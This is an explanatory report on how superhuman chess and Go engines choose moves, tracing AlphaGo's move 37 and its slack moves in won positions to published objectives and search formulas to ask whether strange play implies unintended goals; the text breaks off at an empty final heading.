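# Superhuman game engines: unhuman play in service of an explicit goal

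## What are these engines, and where is their goal written?

A game engine is a program that plays a board game, and the strongest engines for chess and Go play far better than any human. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone and defeated a leading program in each. Anyone can now download superhuman open-source engines such as Stockfish for chess and KataGo for Go. The Stockfish developers write in their FAQ that they can hardly place the program on the human rating scale any more because the gap has become too large to measure.

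Some of the moves that won these games looked like mistakes to expert onlookers, especially move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the odds of that move at 1 in 10,000. Game engines are a good place to examine whether strange behavior implies a strange goal, because their makers wrote the goal down, and most of it fits in a line or two of mathematics.

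### The two games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a connected group with no empty point next to it is removed from the board (Poupart, 2017, lecture slides). At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround; the surrounded area is called territory. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, gives 7.5 points as the typical komi.

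The half point in komi rules out ties. If Black ends with 184 of the board's 361 intersections and White with 177, komi raises White's score to 184.5. White wins by half a point, which counts as much as a win by fifty.

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent has no legal way to parry. A game can also be drawn, for instance when the same position occurs three times or when fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Players give the pieces conventional values (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5, a queen 9) and call the sum of a side's pieces its material. The goal is still checkmate, and a player may give up a queen to force it. But the side with more material usually wins, which makes material a proxy, something that usually goes with the goal and that a player can count long before the end. According to lecture slides from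 the University of Toronto, counting pieces is a good guide in chess but has no equivalent in Go, where it is hard to tell who is ahead until late in the game.

### How an engine picks a move

Chess and Go have too many possible lines of play for a computer to follow each one to its end, though doing so would in principle let it play perfectly. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves; for Go the figures are roughly 250 and 150, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which describes AlphaGo. So engines look ahead part of the way and then estimate how good the resulting position is. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games and machine learning, traces this division between a search function and an evaluation function back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

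AlphaGo relies on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth considering. DeepMind first trained this network to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an internet server. After this training, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time in positions it had not been trained on.

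The next stage was self-play, in which a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the copy's weights to make the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated humans. It then played 30 million more games against itself, which DeepMind used to train a second network, the value network, to estimate the result of a game from a position.

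During a game, AlphaGo uses tree search to combine the two networks. Each pass of the search starts from the current position and follows a sequence of possible moves and replies, choosing the move with the highest Q + u at each step. Q is the average of the evaluations that earlier passes found beyond that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already visited it. The search therefore tries promising moves early, but the bonus shrinks with each visit, so further visits depend increasingly on good evaluations. When a pass reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and with a rollout, in which a fast, crude player finishes the game for both sides to produce a winner. It averages the two results and uses that average to update Q for every move along the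 path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

Stockfish instead uses minimax search, which assumes that each side will choose the reply that is best for itself, and it discards most branches early. According to the Stockfish FAQ, in a search fifty half-moves deep it considers an average of about one and a half moves per turn, out of the twenty to forty that are usually legal.

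### Where "win" enters

An engine's *method* consists of the moves it chooses and the computation behind them. Its *objective* is the quantity the designers wrote into the program or its training. Its *goal* is the result the system actually steers towards, which may not match the objective. The objective is the easiest of the three to establish, because the designers published it.

| Engine | Score of a finished game | What the evaluation learns to predict | What the search maximises during play |
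|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | The winner of self-play games | The average of value-network estimates and rollout results |
| AlphaZero | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | The expected result of self-play games | The average expected result |
| Stockfish (current) | Checkmate outranks every estimate; a draw counts as level | A blend of an engine's evaluation and the game's result | The evaluation that remains after the opponent's best replies |
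| KataGo | Win or loss, plus a smaller amount for the margin | Win or loss; also the final score and the owner of each point | The value of winning plus the smaller amount for the margin |

AlphaGo has the simplest objective. The reward is zero at every move until the game ends. Silver and colleagues describe self-play as turning the policy network towards "the correct goal of winning games" rather than predicting human moves accurately. In matches, however, the search took its suggested moves from the network trained to imitate humans. That network worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play version, presumably because people consider a wider spread of promising moves. The goal of winning entered the search through the value network and the rollouts. AlphaGo also uses this objective to decide when to resign. It does so once its best move has a value below −0.8 on a scale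 from −1 to +1, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

Because games can end in a draw, AlphaZero's value network estimates the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. Slides from the University at Buffalo give the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, as the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. A certain draw therefore has the same value as an even chance of winning or losing. When the search reaches a finished position, AlphaZero uses the true score under the rules instead of the network's estimate. DeepMind added one rule that is not part of chess, which was to stop very long training games and count them as draws.

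The goal of winning is harder to find in Stockfish. Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero defeated, evaluated a position with a weighted sum of features chosen by experts, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, which are all proxies for winning. Winning itself entered only in the search, when a line ended in mate, and in development, when the developers tested changes to the program by playing games. A neural network later took over the evaluation, and the handcrafted version was then removed, in August 2023 according to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's wiki. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, supplied billions of training positions for the network in Stockfish 14.

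Stockfish still prints its evaluation in pawns, but an advantage of 1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. If the search finds a forced route into an endgame that a precomputed table lists as won, the evaluation becomes 200 minus 0.01 for each half-move of the route, so a shorter route scores slightly higher.

KataGo is the one engine of the four whose designer deliberately wrote in something besides the result. If x is the final score difference with komi included, the search maximises the expected value of

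sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards points. In it, x₀ is the score that KataGo predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c is a weight that Wu set at 0.5 and lowered to 0.4 after two days of training. Because the arctangent flattens out, the second term stays between −c and +c. With c at 0.4, any win is therefore worth more than 0.6 and any loss less than −0.6. When the outcome is uncertain, KataGo can still accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for more points. On a full-sized board, a final score ten points better than predicted adds about 0.12, as much as a rise of six percentage points in the chance of winning. Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful to people analysing their own games and to improve its play in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones.

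For all four engines, the rules determine the score of a finished game, so nobody has to judge it. AlphaZero and KataGo use the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go's rules that lets a program score the final position by counting. No one rates the moves for soundness or style, and the count is just as certain even when a game contains dozens of moves that no professional can explain.

An engine has to learn or approximate the evaluation of an *unfinished* game, so an exact objective shows what its makers wanted but does not by itself guarantee that the program will pursue it. DeepMind first trained a value network on complete human games, and the network largely memorised who had won them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When the researchers instead took each position from a different self-play game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226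 and 0.234. Both networks were trained on a correct record of who won, but only the second learned something that carried over to new positions. Even the second had learned to estimate wins only under a komi of 7.5, so DeepMind kept that komi in AlphaGo's handicap games too.

### Strange methods and strange goals

In this report, an *unhuman method* is play that skilled humans would rarely choose or cannot readily explain. An *alien goal* is one the makers did not intend.

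That second definition leaves out something people often have in mind when they call a machine's goal strange, namely that it is unlike a human's. The two come apart in the case of AlphaGo. People sit down at a board for all sorts of reasons. Professionals in China, Korea and Japan enjoy star status and can live well from prize money, as Plaat notes, and a player may also care about a rating, or about not being humiliated, or about leaving behind a beautiful game. AlphaGo's reward has no term for any of this. If it steers towards that reward, its goal is much narrower than Lee Sedol's, and it is still precisely the goal that DeepMind intended. So it is unlike a human's goal without being alien. (Whether an engine has goals in any richer sense, such as wanting to win, is a matter of dispute; "goal" here means only the result towards which the system steers.)

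The inference to be tested is that a system with alien methods probably has alien goals. The stronger of its two forms says that every system with unhuman methods has an alien goal. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that form, provided that the system's play is unhuman and that it steers towards the result its makers wrote down.

The weak form holds only that unhuman methods make an alien goal more likely than it would otherwise be. In the notation of probability:

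P(alien goal | unhuman methods) > P(alien goal | humanlike methods)

A single counterexample cannot touch this, just as one healthy smoker does not show that smoking is harmless. But the claim has an equivalent form, by Bayes' theorem, which is easier to bring evidence to:

P(unhuman methods | alien goal) > P(unhuman methods | intended goal)

The weak form depends on how often systems with ordinary, intended goals also come up with unhuman methods. If they do so as often as systems with alien goals, strange methods are no evidence of strange goals. Engines provide evidence about how often systems with intended goals come up with such methods, at least for tasks where a program can compute the score. They provide much less evidence about systems with alien goals, because that requires examples of systems whose goals went wrong.

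## How did AlphaGo come to play move 37?

AlphaGo played black in its second game against Lee Sedol, in Seoul on 10 March 2016. About an hour into the game, Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones, put the stone for move 37 in a largely open area on the right side of the board. Lee was away from the board. The documentary about the match shows him smoking on an empty terrace at that moment, according to American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries*. After he returned, he took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

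### A stone on the fifth line

Go players name a point by its column, lettered from the left without the letter I, and its row, numbered from the bottom. Lee had just played at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, below two more of his stones at Q14 and R14. AlphaGo played at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line farther from the edge, a move players call a shoulder hit. (Some web pages give K10, the centre of the board.) Lee answered at P11, beside the new stone, and AlphaGo extended towards the centre at O10.

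Shoulder hits are common, but players normally aim them at a stone on the third line. The opponent can push along the side and take the territory beneath his stones, while the attacker gets a wall facing the centre. A fourth-line stone has three points between it and the edge instead of two, so the attacker risks giving up 50% more territory. In return he gets influence in the centre, where territory takes more stones to surround because there is no edge to help enclose it. A speaker in an exhibit by Google Arts & Culture says that move 37 "goes against all conventional teaching". An interviewee in Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) said that people are biased towards the sides and corners, and that AlphaGo has less of this bias and so finds central moves that are hard to grasp.

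Commentators first reacted to the move with disbelief. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank (9-dan) who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, as if the move had been relayed wrongly. quest2realai's *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a blog post that reprints a Wired report from Seoul, quotes one commentator who found the move very strange and another who thought it was a mistake. Redmond later called it "creative" and "unique". Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and had been advising DeepMind since. "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move," he said, and then called it beautiful several times.

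At the press conference after the game, Lee said that he was speechless and that AlphaGo had played a near-perfect game. Motherboard reported that he also said its moves had never seemed unreasonable to him.

*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) explained move 37, a shoulder hit, the same day it was played, connecting it with two earlier moves that had also broken with custom. At move 15 AlphaGo had threatened to cut two of Lee's stones apart, which professionals usually save for much later and never do before extending along the bottom edge. AlphaGo made that extension only at move 29. Kierulf thought that move 37 made the whole sequence work, and he counted ten points of territory for AlphaGo in the area. So move 37 was unhuman more because skilled players would rarely choose it than because they could not explain it.

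### How a search reaches an unlikely move

AlphaGo's search follows the moves with the highest Q + u, the average evaluation so far plus a bonus. Silver and colleagues give the bonus in full:

u = c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is again the policy network's probability for the move, the total is the number of visits to all moves from the same position, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set at 5 for the match against Fan Hui. As the search goes on, the square root grows for every move, but the bottom of the fraction grows only for moves that the search tries. A neglected move's bonus therefore keeps growing until the search tries it, which can take a very long time if P is small.

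DeepMind had a good reason to accept this handicap for unusual moves. In a tournament among versions of AlphaGo, replacing the policy network with a cruder pattern matcher lowered the program's rating by about 800 points. With a gap of just 230 points, the stronger side wins 79% of the games. Human habits are a useful guide to where to look first, but a program that always played the move the policy network rated most likely would never have played at P10.

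An example with invented numbers shows how the search can choose a move to which the policy network gave a low probability. Suppose a position has only two legal moves. The policy network gives the ordinary move A a probability of 0.9999 and the odd move X 0.0001. Every evaluation after A is 0.10 and every evaluation after X is 0.20, on AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1. An unvisited move starts with a Q of 0, and c is 5.

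| Passes so far | Visits to A | Visits to X | Q + u for A | Q + u for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.595 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 58,300 | 58,300 | 0 | 0.1207 | 0.1207 |
| 60,000 | 58,300 | 1,700 | 0.121 | 0.200 |
| 120,000 | 58,300 | 61,700 | 0.130 | 0.200 |

For more than 58,000 passes, the search explores only A. By then A's bonus has shrunk to about 0.02 and X's has risen to 0.12, just enough for the search to try X. It finds a value of 0.20 and sends every pass to X from then on. At about 117,000 passes, X overtakes A in visits and becomes AlphaGo's choice.

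If time ran out at 80,000 passes, A would still have the most visits even though X had the higher value. In this situation, where the most-visited move and the highest-valued move differ, AlphaGo extends the search. The match version also kept searching during the opponent's turn and reused the part of the tree that still applied, so it may have started examining P10 before Lee played Q11.

Real evaluations are noisier than the ones in the example, because half of each comes from a single rollout. If X's first rollout ended in a loss, its first evaluation would be −0.40 instead of 0.20, and the search would not return to X until it had made about 4 million passes. AlphaGo could probably have made even that many in a single turn. A rollout from an empty board takes about a thousandth of a second on one processor thread, and the version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors.

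No term in the formula rewards a move for being surprising. X's low probability only counted against it, and the search selected X because the evaluations favoured it. This counts against the claim that every system with unhuman methods has an alien goal. AlphaGo needed no second aim, such as confusing Lee or showing off, to arrive at move 37. It needed only an estimate of the chance of winning that favoured a move humans rarely play, and a search long enough for that estimate to outweigh the move's low probability.

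The Wired report that quest2realai reprints is imprecise on this point in two places. It says the machine knew the move would make no sense to people and played it anyway. The program did estimate how likely a person was to play the move, but the search used that estimate only to decide which moves to explore. The report also describes the reward in self-play as "the most territory on the board", but the reward depended only on who won, and later in the same game AlphaGo made moves that seemed to give points away.

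### What DeepMind left out

The constants in the worked example come from the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui. DeepMind never published a full description of the version that played in Seoul. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the Seoul version as similar in most regards to the earlier one and lists only the main differences. The Seoul version had larger networks, which DeepMind trained for longer, and it ran on 48 of Google's specialised chips for neural networks.

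The remaining difference, in how the value network was trained, may matter most for move 37. DeepMind had trained the older value network on games that the policy network played against itself without search. For the Seoul match, it trained the value network on fast games that the whole program played against itself, and repeated the procedure several times. Those games would have included moves that the search found but the policy network alone would seldom have tried. Training on them presumably made the value network better at judging the positions that unusual moves lead to.

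The 2016 paper examines one move from an informal game against Fan Hui, giving the value network's estimates, the rollout averages, the policy network's probabilities and each candidate move's share of the visits. Neither paper gives these figures for move 37. In September 2016 DeepMind released commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui and two Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) reported that they include some of AlphaGo's assessments during play. However, an assessment of who is ahead does not show how the search divided its visits among the candidate moves. The toy example therefore shows that the published method can produce such a move, but does not reconstruct what happened in Seoul.

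AlphaGo rescales the policy network's probabilities before its search uses them, and the famous probability for move 37 could be the figure from before or after this rescaling. The rescaling depends on a setting called the softmax temperature, which was 0.67 in the Fan Hui match. On the usual convention, a temperature below 1 makes likely moves likelier and unlikely moves less likely, so a probability of one in ten thousand becomes about one in a million. The search would then take some 350 million passes to get to move X, instead of 58,000.

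Chance also played some part in the choice. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) asks how randomness affected the move. AlphaGo's rollouts are random, and so is the way it turns or mirrors the board each time it consults a network, though it does not pick its final move at random. If two moves were close, a second search of the same position could have led AlphaGo to choose the other one.

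### One in ten thousand

After the game, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, checked the program's numbers for the move in the control room. AlphaGo had estimated the probability that a human would play it at one in ten thousand. This probability, P in the formula, is neither the chance that AlphaGo would play the move nor an estimate of how good the move was.

The policy network learned what "a human" would play from 160,000 games on the KGS server, between players whom the server ranked from 6 to 9 dan. These ranks are on an amateur scale, and 35% of the games were handicap games. The figure is therefore a model's estimate of how often strong players on one server would choose P10 in that position. quest2realai concludes that no professional would make the move, which may have been true in 2016 but does not follow from the figure.

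Moves with such low probabilities are also less rare, taken together, than they sound. When AlphaGo played move 37, the board had 325 empty points. If, for illustration, the network gave 200 of them a probability of one in ten thousand each, and those probabilities were accurate, people would play one of the 200 in 2% of such positions. The games in the training data averaged about 184 moves, or 92 for each player, so at that rate each player would make nearly two such moves per game. Most of them would be blunders, so move 37 was remarkable for being good as well as very improbable.

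Three days later, in game 4, Lee played his most famous move of the match, move 78. According to Google, it also had a one in ten thousand chance of being played by a human. Lee won that game after AlphaGo began playing badly. The speaker in the Google Arts & Culture exhibit cites the figure to support the claim that no experienced player would ever have chosen move 37, but move 78 shows that this doesn't follow. A low probability means that a move is unusual for the population the model learned from, but an exceptional member of that population can still find it.

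Silver also looked up the number because the move had already caused a sensation. AlphaGo made 106 moves in that game alone, and the figure for one of them doesn't show how often the program picked unlikely moves. Measuring how unhuman an engine's play is in general would require counting such moves over many games.

### How good was the move?

Later accounts often treat move 37 as a turning point in the game or beyond it. quest2realai credits it with changing the course of play. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that this "single creative play" demonstrated the potential of AI and signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems.

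Professionals who followed the game considered the move less important. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit", an uncommon use of a familiar technique. He called Lee's answer at P11 "exquisite". He thought control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame, and the only moves he called "brilliant" were AlphaGo's moves 151, 157 and 159. According to a post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, another 9-dan commentator still thought around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a fight at the top of the board.

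Lee remembered the game differently and said he had never felt ahead. Hassabis reported that AlphaGo's own estimate had indicated a win from about the midway point, when the professional commentators could not tell who was leading, as the American Go E-Journal noted. These accounts cannot all be right about who was ahead at each stage. But if the best human judges could not read the position, neither their first alarm at move 37 nor their later admiration is strong evidence of how good the move was. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written during the match, pointed out that chess programs had already found many errors in classic game commentaries.

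Stronger Go engines have since made the same kind of check possible for move 37. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games, won 100–0 against the program that beat Lee, under the time limits of the Seoul match. In December 2019 the Go analysis site AI Sensei published an analysis of the game by another engine, KataGo. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played one other move, waited for the reply, and then played at P10, the same point AlphaGo chose. So the choice of P10 holds up, with a small reservation about the timing.

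Move 37 did not decide the game. Wu, KataGo's developer, has written that modern engines' evaluations barely change over move 37 and the two or three moves that follow. He considers Lee's reply sound and says that both players had other options about as good. A level evaluation does not make the move poor, since the best a player can do in any position is to avoid losing ground, but AlphaGo could apparently have played elsewhere without harm.

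Wu also reports that a recent KataGo network gives P10 a probability of about 25% before any search. AlphaGo's policy network gave the same point one in ten thousand, about 2,500 times less. AlphaGo's network was trained to predict human moves, whereas KataGo's is trained to predict the moves that its own search chooses in self-play. P10 is an obvious candidate for KataGo's network, so the search doesn't have to overcome a low initial probability to find it.

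Wu, a strong amateur player, thinks that calculating far ahead had little to do with how AlphaGo found move 37. The sequences that follow the shoulder hit are fairly simple, and a professional can see the shapes they lead to. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be worth having fifty or a hundred moves later, and no search reaches that far. AlphaGo's judgment came mainly from its value network. It needed the search because its policy network reflected human habits and rated other moves higher.

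Wu thinks move 37 differs only in degree from the surprising moves of human experts. He suggests that a leading professional may find a move by feel that most strong amateurs would never consider, and that engines are further along the same scale. Professionals have also become more open to such moves. Zhou Ruiyang, a 9-dan world champion, said in comments published by Google DeepMind (2017) that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". Nextgov reported that by October 2017 professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's openings in tournaments, including an early invasion of the corner that experts might have thought ill-conceived two years before. They were not yet winning consistently with these openings, perhaps because they did not know how to follow them up.

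## Why did AlphaGo give points away when it was ahead?

Besides moves like move 37, which few people would have thought of, AlphaGo made moves that simply looked weak, usually late in a game it was winning. It passed up points that strong players could see were available, or let the opponent catch up a little for no apparent reason. Go players call a move that gives up points in a won position a *slack move*.

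According to DeepMind, AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and ignores the margin. One of the program's creators said that, given a choice between a line of play with an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and one with a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points, AlphaGo will take the second. Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player* reports that Hassabis gave the same explanation in May 2017, after AlphaGo won the first of three games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Google gives the margin of that game as half a point, the smallest possible.

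### A safe win and a big win

On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1, the safe line in DeepMind's example is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the ambitious line 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. To work out the expected margin, one also has to know how heavily each line loses when it fails, which the example leaves open. Suppose that both lose by 20 points:

Safe line: 0.99 × 1.5 − 0.01 × 20 ≈ 1.3 points

Ambitious line: 0.80 × 20 − 0.20 × 20 = 12 points

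By this measure, the ambitious line is better by more than ten points. It would remain better unless its losses averaged about 74 points, a crushing defeat. The two objectives therefore lead to different choices under almost any realistic assumption, and an onlooker who judges by the margin will think AlphaGo has given away ten points.

Irpan (2016), a blogger who had used tree search in his own research and wrote about the match after each game, thought explanations of this kind were still misleading because they suggest that AlphaGo looks at both margins and then decides to be careful. AlphaGo compares only the chances of winning, 99% and 80%, and points affect its choice only by changing those chances.

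How much they change them depends on the stage of the game. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *SAI*, describe a Go engine whose neural network learns the relation between points and winning explicitly. In a slightly simplified notation, the relation is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is the expected lead in points, with komi included, and β expresses how reliable that estimate is. SAI's network learned high values of β for positions near the end of a game, when little can still change. For example, with a ten-point lead and an invented β of 0.3, giving away five points lowers the chance of winning from 95% to 82%. With an invented β of 2, giving away five points lowers it from almost exactly 100% to 99.995%.

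At that stage, nearly every sensible move wins, so an objective that counts only wins hardly distinguishes between them. Wu points out that when all the evaluations are equal, the search formula divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities. AlphaGo's move then depends on those probabilities and on small errors in the evaluations. Baudiš (2011) had already found that tree search in earlier Go programs chose moves badly in positions with an extreme advantage or disadvantage, because the differences between moves were small compared with the noise.

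Irpan considered two explanations for a move that gives up points. Either the search has made a mistake, or the move raises the chance of winning, for example by forcing a series of replies that leaves less room for surprises. He called the second "consolidation" and thought it was the more likely explanation whenever the engine went on to win. A consolidating move is better than the one a person would have played. But an engine can also give up points without gaining any safety, by choosing a move that is merely no worse than the person's, because both moves win and its goal doesn't depend on the margin.

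### Move 167

The best-known slack move came in the second game against Lee Sedol. With move 166, Lee threatened AlphaGo's territory at the top of the board. AlphaGo's reply, move 167, seemed to give him a fighting chance, and commentators said it looked like a blatant mistake. An Younggil, however, suggested that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might more accurately be seen as "a declaration of victory".

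Kierulf thought that AlphaGo let Lee have what he wanted at the top and secured points in the centre instead, which count just the same. If he is right, move 167 was an exchange that onlookers mistook for a slack move.

The rest of the game is compatible with both accounts. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned after move 211. So AlphaGo had not let its lead shrink to a point and a half, and it could lose whatever points move 167 gave up and still win. An's phrase fairly describes what an onlooker could have inferred from the move, but it doesn't describe a purpose, since nothing in AlphaGo's search rewards it for telling the opponent how the game stands.

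A stranger case came in game 5, where AlphaGo played White. At move 58, it let Lee kill a whole group of white stones. Fan Hui says in *Game 5*, a commentary released by DeepMind, that the move was foolish from the human point of view. He wondered whether AlphaGo's play was breaking down as it had in game 4, but the program's data showed that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. That estimate was 56% at move 26 and above 70% by move 68.

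AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was only 56%, so indifference between two certain wins cannot explain this move. Fan thinks the dead stones kept some value, because they later helped White with a large move at the bottom. But he also thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game immediately. If so, the move was a mistake even by AlphaGo's own objective, and the estimate stayed steady only because the program failed to detect the mistake.

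Lee apparently judged the position by what he had captured. Fan describes him as going "from hell to paradise" and believes that feeling ahead led Lee to play safe at move 79, perhaps the move he regretted most in the match. By move 144, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 92%, although its lead in points was small and stayed small until Lee resigned at move 280. Irpan heard that AlphaGo would have won by 2.5 points.

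### Why the moves looked like errors

Human players also want to win, but they collect points as a proxy for safety because they can't be sure of their own judgment. As Irpan explains, a player whose count may be off by two points cannot relax with a lead of one. A larger lead leaves room for mistakes.

In terms of SAI's formula, a person usually has a lower β than a strong engine in the same position. With β at 0.3, the five surplus points in the example were worth 13 percentage points of win probability, so giving them away for nothing would have been a blunder. Two players with the same goal can therefore disagree about a move because one is less certain how the game will end.

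People also play more loosely when they are ahead, though less so than AlphaGo. Wu notes that strong players in many strategy games choose simple options when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing. Irpan makes a similar point, but adds that computers do it much better because an engine has an exact measure of its own uncertainty. That reason goes too far. In game 4, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high for several moves after Lee's move 78 before it fell. An engine that overestimates its chances may give away points that would have saved it, whereas a person who had kept those points would have been protected.

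After hearing DeepMind's explanation, some onlookers overused it. Irpan writes that during game 5 they took every slack move as a sign that AlphaGo calculated it was ahead, and every aggressive move as a sign that it calculated it was behind. He saw some correlation, but not such a consistent one.

AlphaGo's play looked strange partly because DeepMind had given it a slightly different objective from the one onlookers had in mind. As Yudkowsky observed during the match (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, 2016), nobody had put visible territory into the program's objective. This complicates the case against inferring strange goals from strange methods, because the slack moves were evidence about AlphaGo's goal. They suggested, correctly, that it was not trying to win by as much as possible. But it would have been wrong to conclude that AlphaGo had a goal its makers did not intend, since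 the moves conflicted with an assumption that the audience held and DeepMind had never shared.

### What happens when the objective changes

If the objective explains the slack moves, an engine with a different objective should make fewer of them. Morandin and colleagues tested this with SAI on a 9×9 board. When SAI is ahead, its operators can make it evaluate positions with a less favourable komi than the real one. This makes the game look closer, so the search keeps favouring moves that gain points.

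SAI won by more points but less often when it played for a larger margin. Three strong versions played White against copies of themselves. When they played only to win, they won 69.2% of their games, by an average of 8.9 points. With a greedy setting that switched on whenever SAI's estimated chance of winning was above 50%, they won by an average of 22.4 points but won only 52.5% of their games. Against a much weaker opponent, the setting raised the average winning margin from 7.5 to 36.2 points and lowered the share of wins from 97.2% to 90.7%. The networks were the same throughout, so the change in style came from the change in what the search maximised.

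In a second experiment, the researchers looked for slack moves directly. They compared SAI, on a less extreme point-seeking setting, with Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that plays only to win. They randomly chose 20 of each engine's wins against the same weak opponent. Two strong amateurs examined the 40 games without knowing which engine had played in which. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's 20 wins and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI had won by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3.

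Then the two engines played each other, and Leela Zero, the one with more apparent mistakes, won 359 games out of 400. Its extra mistakes are therefore very unlikely to have come from a lack of skill. A difference in objective explains them well, although the engines also had different networks.

KataGo's designer added a small, bounded reward for points to the value of winning. In a won position, the value of winning is the same for every sensible move, so the reward for points decides between them. That reward grows fastest around the score KataGo predicted at the start of the search, so the search favors moves that pick up easy points over gambles on a huge win.

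The table compares KataGo's objective with the other two on DeepMind's example, and adds a third line of play that has a 95% chance of winning by 20 points. Each line is again assumed to lose by 20 points when it fails, and KataGo is assumed to have predicted a ten-point lead before it began to search. The last column uses KataGo's formula for a full-sized board, with a weight of 0.4 on points.

| Line of play | Chance of winning | Expected margin | Value to KataGo |
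|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of winning by 1½ points | 0.99 | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| 80% chance of winning by 20 points | 0.80 | 12 | 0.65 |
| 95% chance of winning by 20 points | 0.95 | 18 | 1.00 |

If KataGo had to choose between only the first two lines, it would make the same choice as AlphaGo. It would take the 20-point win only if the chance of getting it was above about 89%. So KataGo does not simply maximise its margin, even though it is rewarded for points. The reward mainly affects which move it chooses when several are almost equally safe, which is when slack moves occur.

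According to the KataGo project's own description, the reward for score reduces "slack play in the endgame when winning". Wu's paper does not measure by how much, so the best figures on slack moves are still those from SAI's small board. Wu also gave KataGo a tiny preference for passing when playing on would lead to the same score, which speeds up the end of a game.

Predicting the margin helps an engine even if it isn't trying to win by more. When Wu trained KataGo for two days without predictions of the final score and of who would own each point on the board, the engine was 190 rating points weaker. He suggests that a network trained only on who won has to infer which part of the board decided the game, while data on who ended up with each point shows where its predictions were wrong. AlphaGo disregarded the margin because of its objective, not because points are irrelevant to good play.

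Rewarding AlphaGo for points instead of wins would not have improved it. Because the engine averages over many positions, it could then have chosen a small chance of an enormous win over a large chance of winning by half a point, and it would have lost more games. A reward for score also treats a point that decides the game as no more important than any other.

Programmers had found a cruder way to change an engine's style years before. According to Igo Hatsuyōron 120, a website about a famous Go problem, programs between 2009 and 2011 played very safe moves and stopped extending their lead when they were far ahead. When they were far behind, they made irrational moves that would have looked like desperation in a person. Programmers corrected this by changing komi until the program evaluated the game as balanced, and Baudiš studied ways to adjust it automatically. The program was still trying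 to win, but it needed a different number of points.

A rule change that affects only which moves are legal also leaves the goal of winning in place. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) explored alternative rule sets for chess, including one without castling, which moves the king to safety behind a rook. If an engine plays differently under such a rule, it is pursuing the same goal in a changed game.

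### Perfect play from a table

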